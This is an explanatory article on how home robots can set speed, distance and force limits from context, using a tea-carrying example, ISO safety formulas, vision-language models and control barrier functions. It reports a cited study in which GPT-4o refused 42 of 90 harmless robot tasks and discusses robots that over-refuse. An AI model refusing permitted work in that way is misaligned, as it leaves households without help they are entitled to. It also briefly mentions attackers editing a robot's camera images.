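# How robots can judge from their surroundings how careful to be

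## What caution means for a robot, and why no one can fix it in advance

A robot that works among people has to decide how fast to move, how much room to leave, how hard to grip, and when to stop or ask. Most robots in service today rarely face these decisions. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around five million. These machines repeat a single task, such as painting cars, in a space that people have arranged around them. General-purpose robots instead try to follow instructions in ordinary language, in rooms that nobody has prepared for them. They are still few and unreliable, but their numbers are growing. Makers shipped roughly 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is about 82,000. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. A robot that makes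 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. How much each mistake matters depends on where it happens and how carefully the robot was moving.

A home robot is carrying a mug of hot tea across a kitchen. A laptop lies on the counter along its path, and an adult stands by the sink. A toddler who lives in the house may be behind the kitchen island, out of view of the robot's camera.

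A robot's caution level is the combined setting of its speed, distance, force and route, and its readiness to look again, ask, stop or refuse. On this errand, the robot can cross quickly or slowly, and pass the adult at arm's length or at two metres. It can hold the mug loosely or tightly, and press lightly or firmly on whatever it touches. It can take the short route over the counter or a longer one around the laptop. It can also turn its camera to look behind the island, ask the adult where the child is, stop, or refuse the errand.

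More caution about one harm can mean less about another, so it is a little misleading to speak of a single "level" of caution. For example, braking harder to avoid a collision can spill what a robot is carrying. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) made a robot arm stop suddenly while it held an open cylinder of water, 80 mm across and filled to 60 mm. A stop planned without regard to the liquid took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26.4 degrees. Their own method models the liquid as a pendulum and recomputes, twenty times a second, the fastest stop that keeps the tilt near 5 degrees. That stop took 0.99 seconds and tilted the water by 5.0 degrees. In a container of that width, the two tilts raise the water at the wall by about 20 mm and 3.5 mm, so the faster stop would spill tea from a similar mug filled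 to within two centimetres of the top.

The gentler stop does not always take longer. From another point in the same movement, both stops took about 0.7 seconds, and the liquid-aware one still caused less sloshing (5.7 degrees against 8.9). The pendulum model fits only simple shapes such as cylinders, and real mugs are harder to model, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but are not a specification for carrying tea.

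Giving up is similarly complicated, because a robot that abandons the errand halfway still has a full mug in its gripper. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a position paper with thought experiments but no new trials, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. They argue that the robot should reroute or stop if a chair blocks its path, put the drink somewhere secure before acting on a new request, and limit its speed or refuse if someone orders it to move unsafely fast. They call an errand that fails without hurting anyone "safe noncompletion", and they want evaluators to score it separately from an unnecessary refusal.

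### Harm, likelihood and delay

Choosing how careful to be involves three questions: what could be harmed, how likely the harm is, and how much delay is worth it to avoid the harm. People tend to answer all three at once ("careful with that"), but each answer depends on different evidence, and a robot can get one right and another wrong.

To judge what a spill could harm, a robot needs to know about tea, skin and laptops. *How would you like your tea, vicar?* (2010), a study in the journal *Burns*, found that black tea in a 230 ml ceramic mug was still above 65 °C after ten minutes in a room at 22 °C. Milky drinks started lower, at 75 to 77 °C, but the study warns that neither adding cold milk nor waiting ten minutes rules out a full-thickness burn, one that destroys the whole depth of the skin. The same spill is worse for the toddler than for the adult. Froehlich, Schomberg and colleagues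 (2025) note in *652 Scald Burns in Children Under 3 Years* that the youngest children burn more deeply because their skin and the tissue beneath it are thin.

The chance of harm depends on where the child is and what the robot does with the mug. According to the University of Nottingham's *Keeping Children Safe*, leaving a hot drink within a child's reach or passing one over a child greatly raises the chance of a scald, and a drink can still scald 15 minutes after it is made. The tea study reports that 1,100 children under five are scalded each year after pulling a hot drink onto themselves.

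The risk of a harm is its probability multiplied by its severity, and the total risk is the sum over all possible harms. Suppose somebody judges a toddler's scald to be a thousand times worse than a ruined laptop. Then a 1-in-10,000 chance of the scald carries the same risk as a 1-in-10 chance of ruining the laptop. The possibility that a child is nearby, even if no camera has seen one, can therefore add more to the total risk than a laptop in plain view.

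No measurement, even with better cameras, can settle how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth. A robot is over-cautious when it slows, stops, asks or refuses where a careful person would carry on. This does harm too, though milder harm, because each detour and each question takes up the household's time and attention. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out that robots which hand decisions back to people too readily can overwhelm them and defeat much of the purpose of having a robot. Somebody, whether a manufacturer, a regulator or the household, therefore has to decide how much delay to accept.

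### Physical safety and semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues divide the dangers of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. Contextual hazards arise where safety depends on the wider situation as well as on the robot's physical state. Misalignment is behaviour that goes against people's values even though the user meant no harm. For example, a robot may crush a bag of chips when asked to pick it up, or it may hurt nobody but still feel unsafe because people cannot predict what it will do. Adversarial actors are people who misuse the robot or attack it, for instance by editing a caution sign out of its camera image. Choosing a caution level mostly concerns contextual hazards, which Sinha and colleagues divide into physical and semantic hazards.

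Physical safety means avoiding harm that can be described by positions, speeds and forces alone, such as a collision. An engineer defines a set of unsafe physical states and keeps the robot out of them. That definition is general and compact, and decades of work in control theory and motion planning build on it.

Semantic safety means avoiding harm that one can foresee only by knowing what things are. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, leaving a blanket on a space heater, and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. In the blueberry case, the robot's movement may be faultless, with a slow approach, a light grip and no contact with the child. The handover is still dangerous because the child is one year old, will probably eat the blueberry, and can choke on it whole, and a distance sensor can't detect any of these facts.

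They do not think a clear line separates the two kinds. They describe a spectrum with two axes: how much the judgement depends on context, and how long the harm takes to appear after the robot's mistake. Semantic hazards lie further out on both. Some of their examples and some from the kitchen fall roughly in this order:

| Hazard | What the robot has to know | Time until the harm |
|---|---|---|
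| The arm strikes the adult's elbow | Where the elbow is and how fast the arm is moving | None |
| Hard braking throws tea onto the adult | Also that the mug is full and the tea hot | Under a second |
| Tea spills into the laptop | What the mug holds, and that liquid ruins electronics | Seconds to minutes |
| A one-year-old receives an uncut blueberry | The child's age, and what children do with blueberries | Seconds to minutes |
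| The robot leaves the mug at the counter's edge | That a toddler lives here and can reach the edge | Minutes |
| A blanket stays on a space heater | That heaters produce heat and blankets burn | Minutes to hours |

The times are rough, but they matter to a designer. A force sensor detects a collision as it happens, but no sensor detects a problem when the robot sets the mug down at the counter's edge. By the time the child reaches up for the mug, the robot may be in another room.

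Context also includes things that are hard to see. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University pairs settings in which the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, such as moving an arm fast in free space or beside a human hand, and pouring water into a cup or near a keyboard. Another pair contrasts lifting a closed rigid box with lifting an open container that has something in it. Tsai and colleagues describe a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot can move the lamp without touching anything else and still drag the pitcher off the table.

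### Why a fixed rule fails

A manufacturer that writes a single rule for hot drinks with the toddler in mind might require the robot to move at 0.1 metres per second and halt whenever part of the floor is out of view. The robot would then need 40 seconds to cross four metres of kitchen, compared with four seconds at 1 metre per second. Worse, it would hardly ever set off, even in an empty house, because some part of a kitchen floor is nearly always hidden behind an island or an open door. If the rule is written for the empty house instead, the robot takes the short route at full speed, and when a child steps out from behind the island, it arrives with a full mug above the child's head. A compromise of 0.4 metres per second wastes time in the empty house and is probably still too fast beside a toddler.

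Some safety rules can be written in advance. Standards bodies already publish limits on contact force and on distance from people, and these carry over from room to room fairly well because they concern the human body. Rules about objects are harder to write in advance because each kind of situation needs its own, and the number grows fast. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes each hazard by a pair of objects and one of five spatial relations to avoid, such as passing above. With 100 kinds of object in a kitchen, that makes 49,500 combinations (100 × 99 × 5). Most are harmless, but somebody would have to check them all, and the count leaves out whether the mug is full, who is in the room and what the robot touched earlier. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues conclude that no predefined set of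 hazards could cover an open-ended environment.

The right level of caution can also change while every object stays where it is. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give the example of a hallway where a robot should drive one way when it is crowded, another when it is empty, and perhaps a third in an emergency. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that static thresholds cannot adapt as people's trust and expectations change while they live with a robot.

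The rules people live by seem to be short, and a designer should build such rules into a robot. The Scar Free Foundation's *SafeTea relaunched following rise in hot drink burns among children* (2025) tells parents not to pass a hot drink over a child, which covers much of what could go wrong in the kitchen. But the rule doesn't specify a speed or a distance. To follow it, a robot has to recognise the drink as hot and the child as a child, and decide what to do when a child might be behind the kitchen island. A designer can fix the principle in advance, but the robot has to judge from the room how much caution satisfies it. Ravichandran and colleagues build their system on this division. It starts from a broad guideline, such as following pedestrian social norms, and derives particular limits from what the camera shows.

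There is some direct evidence that a robot moves objects more safely when it knows what the things around it are. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues had a robot arm move a coffee cup next to a laptop, five times with plain obstacle avoidance and five times with a model that first examined the scene for hazards. The cup reached its place in all ten runs, but it stayed clear of the space above the laptop in only one of the five runs with plain obstacle avoidance, compared with all five with the hazard model. Five runs per method is a small sample, and the hazard model did less well in simulation. Across ten arrangements of the objects, 60% of simulated runs were both complete and safe with the hazard model, compared with 10% without it.

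The same experiments also show over-caution. When GPT-4o, the model tested, had only the written task, it rejected 42 of 90 runs with no hazard. Adding an image of the scene did not help (49 rejections), but with both the image and a fixed menu of safety functions to choose from, it rejected none. The model's age explains part of this, since GPT-6 and several other recent models rejected no acceptable task even without the menu.

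### From camera to motion

Software that assesses a room in this way usually relies on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a picture of the kitchen and a description of the errand, a VLM can output text saying that the tea should not pass above the laptop. Other software then has to turn that text into geometry, because it can't control the robot's motors directly.

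Ravichandran and colleagues lay out the steps for a mobile robot. The VLM identifies what to avoid and where, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. Another model finds the sign in the image, and depth measurements turn its outline into a region of real space. A safety filter, which is software between the planner and the motors, then changes commands only as much as needed to keep the robot within set limits. In the kitchen, the region would be a column of air above the laptop, and the filter would bend the mug's path around it and leave the rest unchanged.

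A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, with no separate step at which an engineer could read off a limit. Kim and colleagues argue that even a well-trained VLA needs an outside check it cannot bypass. They want more than one kind of check, because a filter that tracks positions and forces cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous, while a model that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* takes a similar view of the company's own robots, comparing semantic, physical and operational safety to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

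Later steps do not correct a mistake made early in the chain. If a VLM mistakes the laptop for a tray, the filter will let the tea pass directly over it. Tsai and colleagues note that Ravichandran and colleagues ran 30 trials on a four-legged robot, and that the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from the filter failing to enforce a correct boundary.

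## Start from the limits that safety standards set

Some limits should hold even when a robot has misjudged its surroundings. Industrial safety standards give formulas for two of them: how close a moving machine may come to a person and how hard it may hit one. The designer of a home robot can start from these formulas, but the committees that wrote them had factories in mind, and several of their assumptions fail in a kitchen with a toddler.

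### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), is for the integrator, the firm that turns the robot into a complete machine by adding a gripper, a program and a workplace. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025. They have been harmonised standards in the European Union since 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A machine built to them is therefore presumed to meet the legal safety requirements that they cover.

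Companies that follow the standard must assess and reduce the risks of their machine, including those from misuse they could reasonably foresee. Part 2 requires an emergency stop, a protective stop that ends hazardous motion when a protective device detects someone, and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 0.25 m/s. These functions are safety-rated, meaning the builder must show that they fail rarely enough to meet a level set in the standard. Part 1 now also puts very weak robots in Class 1, which has lighter control requirements, and all others in Class 2.

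The 2011 editions did not deal with robots that share a workspace with people. ISO filled that gap in 2016 with a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive framework for such work. The 2025 edition of Part 2 includes most of it. The formula for keeping a distance is now in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. The limits on force and pressure are in Annex M, which is only informative. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that ISO carried the methods for contact into Annex M unchanged.

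ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can now count as collaborative, and an application includes the robot, gripper, object, program and task. This makes sense in a kitchen, where an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a full mug.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the four collaborative modes that ISO/TS 15066 described: a safety-rated monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. ISO now puts the last three under collaborative applications and monitored standstill under general safety functions. In hand guiding, a person steers the robot by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops according to its measured distance from a person, so that it is still before the two can touch. Power and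 force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow and soft enough to stay below set force and pressure limits. A robot carrying a mug of tea would probably need separation monitoring to cross the kitchen and force limiting to hand over the mug.

### How much distance to keep

The distance that a robot must keep depends on how far it and the person can travel before it comes to rest. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 term by term:

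S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose the home robot is moving at 1 m/s towards the adult at the sink, and the adult turns and walks towards it. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Sr | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
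| Ss | The robot's movement while it brakes evenly | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| C, Zd and Zr | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor registers it, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Combined margin | 0.20 m |
| S | Separation distance | Sum | 1.09 m |

The 1.6 m/s is a fixed constant, not an estimate of this adult's walking speed. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), it comes from ISO 13855, which sets 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so only that edition applies. Many research papers still quote the 2016 specification, so a builder should check every term and constant against Annex L before relying on it.

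More than half of the 1.09 metres comes from the person's movement, so the distance depends heavily on the assumed human speed. Assuming 2.0 m/s, for a reaching arm, increases it to 1.25 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes only 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. It also assumes a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. These values give a separation of about 0.35 metres if the robot brakes evenly. Using 2.0 m/s for the person would increase that to about 0.63 metres for the same robot.

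Slowing down shortens the distance the robot must keep from a person, because a slower robot stops sooner and so gives the person less time to approach. With the same brakes, the kitchen robot needs 0.69 metres at 0.5 m/s and 0.51 metres at 0.25 m/s.

A robot can slow down gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around that. The robot runs at its normal speed when both fields are clear, slows linearly as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the protective field ended at 1.09 metres and the warning field at 2 metres, a robot with a normal speed of 1 m/s would move at 0.45 m/s when an adult was 1.5 metres away.

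The robot cannot rely on the current distance alone, because the gap can keep shrinking while it brakes. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore predicts the smallest gap over the whole braking movement, assuming the person's acceleration stays constant, and limits the robot's commands accordingly. Neither method accounts for a person the sensors haven't detected. If the robot passes within 1.09 metres of the corner of the kitchen island, the toddler can come into view already inside the separation distance.

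### How fast a robot may be moving when it hits someone

Power and force limiting calculates a robot's speed from the force that a body part can bear. Zanella and colleagues derive the relation from a simple collision. The robot is a block of mass mR moving at speed v, the body part is a block of mass mH at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. On contact, the spring compresses until both blocks move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is mR × v / (mR + mH).

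By that moment the blocks have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where μ = mR × mH / (mR + mH) is their combined effective mass. The spring has taken up this energy. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives

v = F / √(μk)

At any higher speed, the force on the body would rise above F. A heavier robot or stiffer flesh lowers the permitted speed.

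For an adult's chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control* lists a maximum force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit applies to sustained contact. Zanella and colleagues explain that ISO/TS 15066 allows at least double that, or 280 N, for contact of less than half a second. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, the reduced mass μ is 10.9 kg and the speed limit is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 m/s.

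Suppose the robot now recognises a toddler, and its software replaces the adult's 40 kg with a child's torso of 10 kg. The combined mass falls to 6 kg and the speed limit rises to about 0.72 m/s. Correctly identifying a child would therefore let the robot hit the child a third faster than it may hit an adult.

The algebra is correct. A light body moves away from a blow more easily, so less of the energy goes into compressing it. But the calculation wrongly leaves F at 280 N, which was set for adults. If a child's chest could bear only 208 N, the limit would return to 0.54 m/s, and if it could bear half the adult force, the limit would be 0.36 m/s. The stiffness would have to change too, because a child's chest is not just a smaller version of an adult's. The formula needs the child's own values for all three quantities to give a usable answer.

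Even for adults, the result depends on how one reads the specification. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains that ISO/TS 15066 lets a designer calculate a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus the full mass of its load. An arm with 28 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg mug would then have an effective mass of 15 kg. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) calls this model "simplified and inaccurate" and points to an alternative that computes the effective mass from the robot's dynamics, because it varies with the arm's posture and direction of motion.

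The same paper gives four readings of what happens when a robot strikes a person who cannot move away. If the adult's back is against the counter, the body cannot recoil, so μ becomes the robot's full 15 kg. The robot may then move at 0.46 m/s if the brief-contact limit of 280 N applies to the impact, but at only 0.23 m/s if the sustained limit of 140 N applies from the start. The lower speed is below the reduced-speed function's 0.25 m/s, although *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) interprets a final draft of ISO 10218-2 as treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. A careful designer would use the lower speed wherever the robot could trap someone.

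The standard limits pressure as well as force. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits are particularly important for sharp edges. The corner of a gripper can exceed them at a force that would be acceptable from a padded forearm.

### Whose pain set the limits

Zanella and colleagues trace the contact limits to two bodies of German research. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the force and pressure at which pain began at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. Germany's accident insurers had earlier recommended force levels that carry a low risk of minor injury. Both covered only slow, sustained contact. ISO added the doubling for brief impacts afterwards, and Zanella and colleagues consider it consistent with experimental and biomechanical evidence.

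The Mainz figures therefore mark where pain starts in healthy adults, which leaves people like them some margin before injury. They do not show how much margin a two-year-old or a frail 85-year-old would have. The thin skin that makes a toddler's scalds deeper is a reason to expect lower tolerances in toddlers, but burn records do not give a force in newtons.

The standard that does cover these people, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482, offers little help. It applies to users "irrespective of age or capability", but states that there were no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on collisions, such as pain or injury limits, when ISO published it. Individual studies of children or older people may have existed then or appeared since, but a designer in 2014 could not look up an agreed limit for them, as a factory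 integrator could for working adults two years later. Anyone who picks a figure for a child should record where it came from and say if it is a guess.

Age also changes which part of the body the robot hits. An arm moving at counter height would hit an adult around the waist and a two-year-old at about the head, so a chest limit may be the wrong one to start from, even if corrected for age.

### The standards for robots in homes

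The tea-carrying robot falls outside ISO 10218 for several reasons. The series covers workplaces that keep the public out and admit only "working adults". ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access. It also excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, and loads whose nature could be dangerous, such as molten metal or acids. A mug of tea at 70 °C over a child's head is arguably such a load.

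ISO 13482 is the closest fit. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots and robots that physically assist or carry people. It extends where appropriate to pets and property, so in principle it covers the laptop too. ISO confirmed this edition in 2020, and it was still current in June 2026. By then the revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final-draft stage, in which ISO's members vote on approval. The revision widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in private and commercial use.

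Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the draft avoids the hardest part of the problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that people and home robots continually change each other's behaviour, so safety cannot be a fixed property of the machine. The draft covers hazard identification, risk assessment and use scenarios, but Lee says it has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for the hazards that arise between person and robot. Children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home.

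Lee also asks whose way of walking should set the baseline, and who decides what risk is acceptable. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet according to Lee the working groups do not systematically represent them. The 1.6 m/s walking speed and the healthy adult's pain threshold in the formulas above are both choices about whom to treat as normal.

Some points count in ISO's favour. According to the abstract of the final draft, the standard uses the conditions of physical contact to set requirements, so the criticism is fairest for hazards other than impact, such as a robot startling someone on the stairs. ISO standards are voluntary, and governments are responsible for enforcement. They can give a standard legal weight, as the EU has done with ISO 10218. Without recognised injury data, a committee would also have to invent a limit for children, which manufacturers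 might then treat as proven. These points don't excuse the lack of test methods, because two manufacturers can assess the same hazard in the same kitchen, reach opposite conclusions, and both claim to have followed the standard. In a related point about factories, Zanella and colleagues consider safety to depend on the task, the surroundings and what people do, as well as on the robot.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

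Engineers often rely on cutting power as a last resort, which works for an arm with brakes that is bolted to a bench. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall over, and in the kitchen it would be holding a mug of hot tea.

ISO is preparing a separate standard for such machines, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1). It covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an earlier stage than the ISO 13482 revision had reached. It too applies only to industrial sites, and it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots in homes. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into applications. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 25874) is at the even earlier working-draft stage and would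 collect the requirements that industrial and service robots have in common.

The separation formula is also harder to apply to a robot that has to balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a humanoid behind a light curtain and finds that its stopping time depends on the software that keeps it upright and on where it is in its stride. Nobody has certified the chain of reactions that stops the robot, so the paper calculates the distance from the longest stopping time measured in its experiments and presents it as an estimate of the worst case, not a certified separation. The robot can also walk towards the person, which adds its speed to theirs.

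China has moved faster on humanoids. Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that its market regulator approved a first set of six national standards in October 2026, and that they take effect on 1 April 2027. They mostly describe what a competent humanoid should be able to do. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85%. E Lei, who leads standards work at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that headed the drafting of the motion-control part, calls such figures a minimum. A minimum that allows one failed grasp in ten would be far too low as a safety level for handling a mug of tea.

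The recommended top speed for a humanoid approaching a person is 0.5 m/s, about half an adult's strolling pace. This limit is easy to test and explain, but it does not guarantee that a collision will be harmless. If a 60 kg humanoid walks into an adult's chest with its whole weight behind the contact, the formula from ISO/TS 15066 gives a limit of 0.36 m/s. A robot that yields on contact could go faster, and the limit for a child is unknown.

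Binding rules are still at the planning stage. On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), gives the public from 3 to 9 December to comment on whether to go ahead. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, name three of the standards, on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The ethics standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and to have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. Zhou and Zhang mention child care and elder care among the settings that prompted it. The mechanical standard is more likely to limit force and speed, but builders cannot design to it yet.

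### Tighten a certified limit, never loosen it

A home robot will therefore have at least two sources of caution. One is the set of limits that an engineer has fixed, tested and tied to safety-rated sensors and brakes. The other is whatever a VLM or another learned model infers from the scene. The two will sometimes conflict, so the designer needs a rule for combining them.

A robot should use the caution it infers from its surroundings only to tighten certified limits. It always takes the lower of the certified and inferred speeds, the lower of the two forces and the greater of the two distances. If the certified speed limit is 0.54 m/s and the VLM outputs 0.2 m/s because there are toys on the floor, the robot moves at 0.2 m/s. If the VLM outputs 0.72 m/s after recognising a child and applying the formula, the robot stays at 0.54 m/s.

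That second case is a good argument for the rule, because the robot identified the child correctly and used a respected formula but still reached a dangerous conclusion. The rule makes the error harmless without anybody having to anticipate it.

Allowing the VLM only to tighten the certified limits also keeps the evidence for them valid. Evidence that a protective stop almost never fails covers the sensor, logic and brakes at a particular setting. If a VLM could shrink the distance at which the stop takes effect, the stop would be only as reliable as the VLM, and engineers would have to reassess it after every model update. If the VLM can only tighten the limits, engineers can replace it and the certified limits still hold. Somebody who tampers with the camera image can slow the robot or remove its extra caution, but cannot push it past those limits.

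The rule makes the robot lose time whenever there is evidence that less caution would be enough. Suppose the adult is sitting down, with both hands in view and a phone to one ear. A person would walk past at close range. The robot must still assume that the adult is approaching at 1.6 m/s, so it keeps 1.09 metres away, though 0.45 metres would be enough if the adult stayed still. In a narrow kitchen, it may be unable to pass unless it slows down.

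The robot can recover some of this time without breaking the rule. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that most methods of power and force limiting assume contact is always possible, so they slow the robot even when everyone is far away. Other researchers have proposed switching between force limiting and separation monitoring according to the measured distance. The tighten-only rule permits this, provided that a safety-rated sensor measures the distance. The robot can then speed up in an empty room because it relies on that sensor, not a VLM, to detect that the room is empty.

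A certified limit may also turn out to be stricter than necessary, in which case it should be changed while the robot is out of use and then tested again. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* shows how a factory might collect evidence for such a change. Its system tracks where people stand in a robot cell, maps those positions over time, and derives speeds and safety distances from the layout. It then proposes new zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space. A home robot could gather similar evidence over several weeks, but a qualified person should approve any new limits before the robot uses them.

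It is not always obvious whether a change tightens a limit or loosens it. The separation distance of 1.09 metres is based on a stop of 0.3 seconds, but Hynninen and Kyrki's spill-free stop took 0.99 seconds. A robot that needed that long to stop from 1 m/s would have to stay about 2.5 metres from the adult. To brake as gently and still keep to 1.09 metres, it would have to slow to about 0.39 m/s. A model that makes braking softer therefore loosens a certified limit, and it may do so only if the robot slows down or moves away first. If someone steps inside the distance anyway, the robot has to brake hard for a protective stop, and the tea may spill.

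Over-caution can also build up, because the rule lets every false alarm through and blocks every correction. A model like the GPT-4o setup that rejected 42 of 90 harmless tasks would satisfy the rule but be nearly useless in a kitchen. The certified limits don't restrict needless slowing and refusal, so the designer has to measure them separately.

Toddlers remain the hardest case. A limit of 0.54 m/s suits a healthy adult's chest. The rule allows the robot to go slower for a child, but that extra protection depends entirely on uncertified software working out that a child may be there. A manufacturer can reduce that dependence by certifying a lower speed for households that report having small children, and by making that speed the default until someone says otherwise. At 0.25 m/s, the robot would take 16 seconds to cross four metres of kitchen, compared with about 7 at the adult limit.

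## Turn what the camera sees into limits on motion

Certified limits don't cover laptops, so a robot carrying tea needs further limits, based on what the camera sees, to keep the tea away from one. In several recent systems, a language model or vision-language model identifies what to avoid, and a control barrier function turns this into a speed limit that tightens as the robot gets closer.

### How a control barrier function slows a robot

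A control barrier function h(x) assigns a number to every state x the robot can be in. The number is positive where the robot is allowed to be, zero at the edge of the forbidden region and negative inside it. The simplest choice is the distance to the edge. If the forbidden region is the column of air above the laptop and the mug is 0.4 metres from it, then h = 0.4.

The robot has to satisfy one condition at every moment:

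dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, which is negative while the robot approaches the edge. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows, so the robot may approach the edge no faster than α(h). Ravichandran and colleagues use α(h) = 0.25h, where 0.25 is the gain. Two metres from the edge, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. At 0.4 metres the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at the edge the robot must not move any closer.

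A robot that always approaches as fast as this condition allows takes 6.4 seconds to get from 2 metres to 0.4 metres from the edge and another 6.4 seconds to get to 8 centimetres, and it never reaches the edge. Lowering the gain makes the robot more careful at every distance. With a gain of 0.1, it may approach at only 0.2 m/s when it is 2 metres away and 0.04 m/s when it is 0.4 metres away.

The condition restricts only movement towards the edge. Suppose the mug is 0.4 metres from the laptop's column of air, and the planner requests a diagonal movement of 0.3 m/s towards the column and 0.4 m/s alongside it. The safety filter picks the permitted velocity closest to the requested one. With a gain of 0.25, it cuts the approach speed to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the mug curves around the laptop and slows only from 0.5 to 0.41 m/s.

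A robot that starts outside the forbidden region will stay outside it if the map shows the edge in the right place and the motors deliver the velocity set by the filter. The second requirement matters for heavy robots because they cannot change speed instantly. For these robots, engineers use a longer version of the condition that also limits acceleration.

The type of object can affect this calculation in two places. In *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) enlarge the forbidden region around riskier objects and lower the gain there. They had a person use a joystick to steer a small wheeled robot towards a basketball and towards a dog, twelve times each. The filter first intervened 0.36 metres from the ball and 0.56 metres from the dog. The robot's closest approach averaged 0.14 metres for the ball and 0.41 metres for the dog.

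In simulated rooms, enlarging the margins around high-risk objects reduced collisions with them from 14.6% to 11.6% of runs, but the robot got 53% of the way to its goal on average, down from 67%. Zhang and colleagues assume that somebody has already chosen the margin and gain for each class of object, so their filter can treat a dog differently from a ball only because the designers ranked dogs above balls.

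### Keeping tea away from a laptop

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to the tea errand. People steered a robot arm holding a cup of water near a laptop, and nobody had given the filter a rule about water and electronics.
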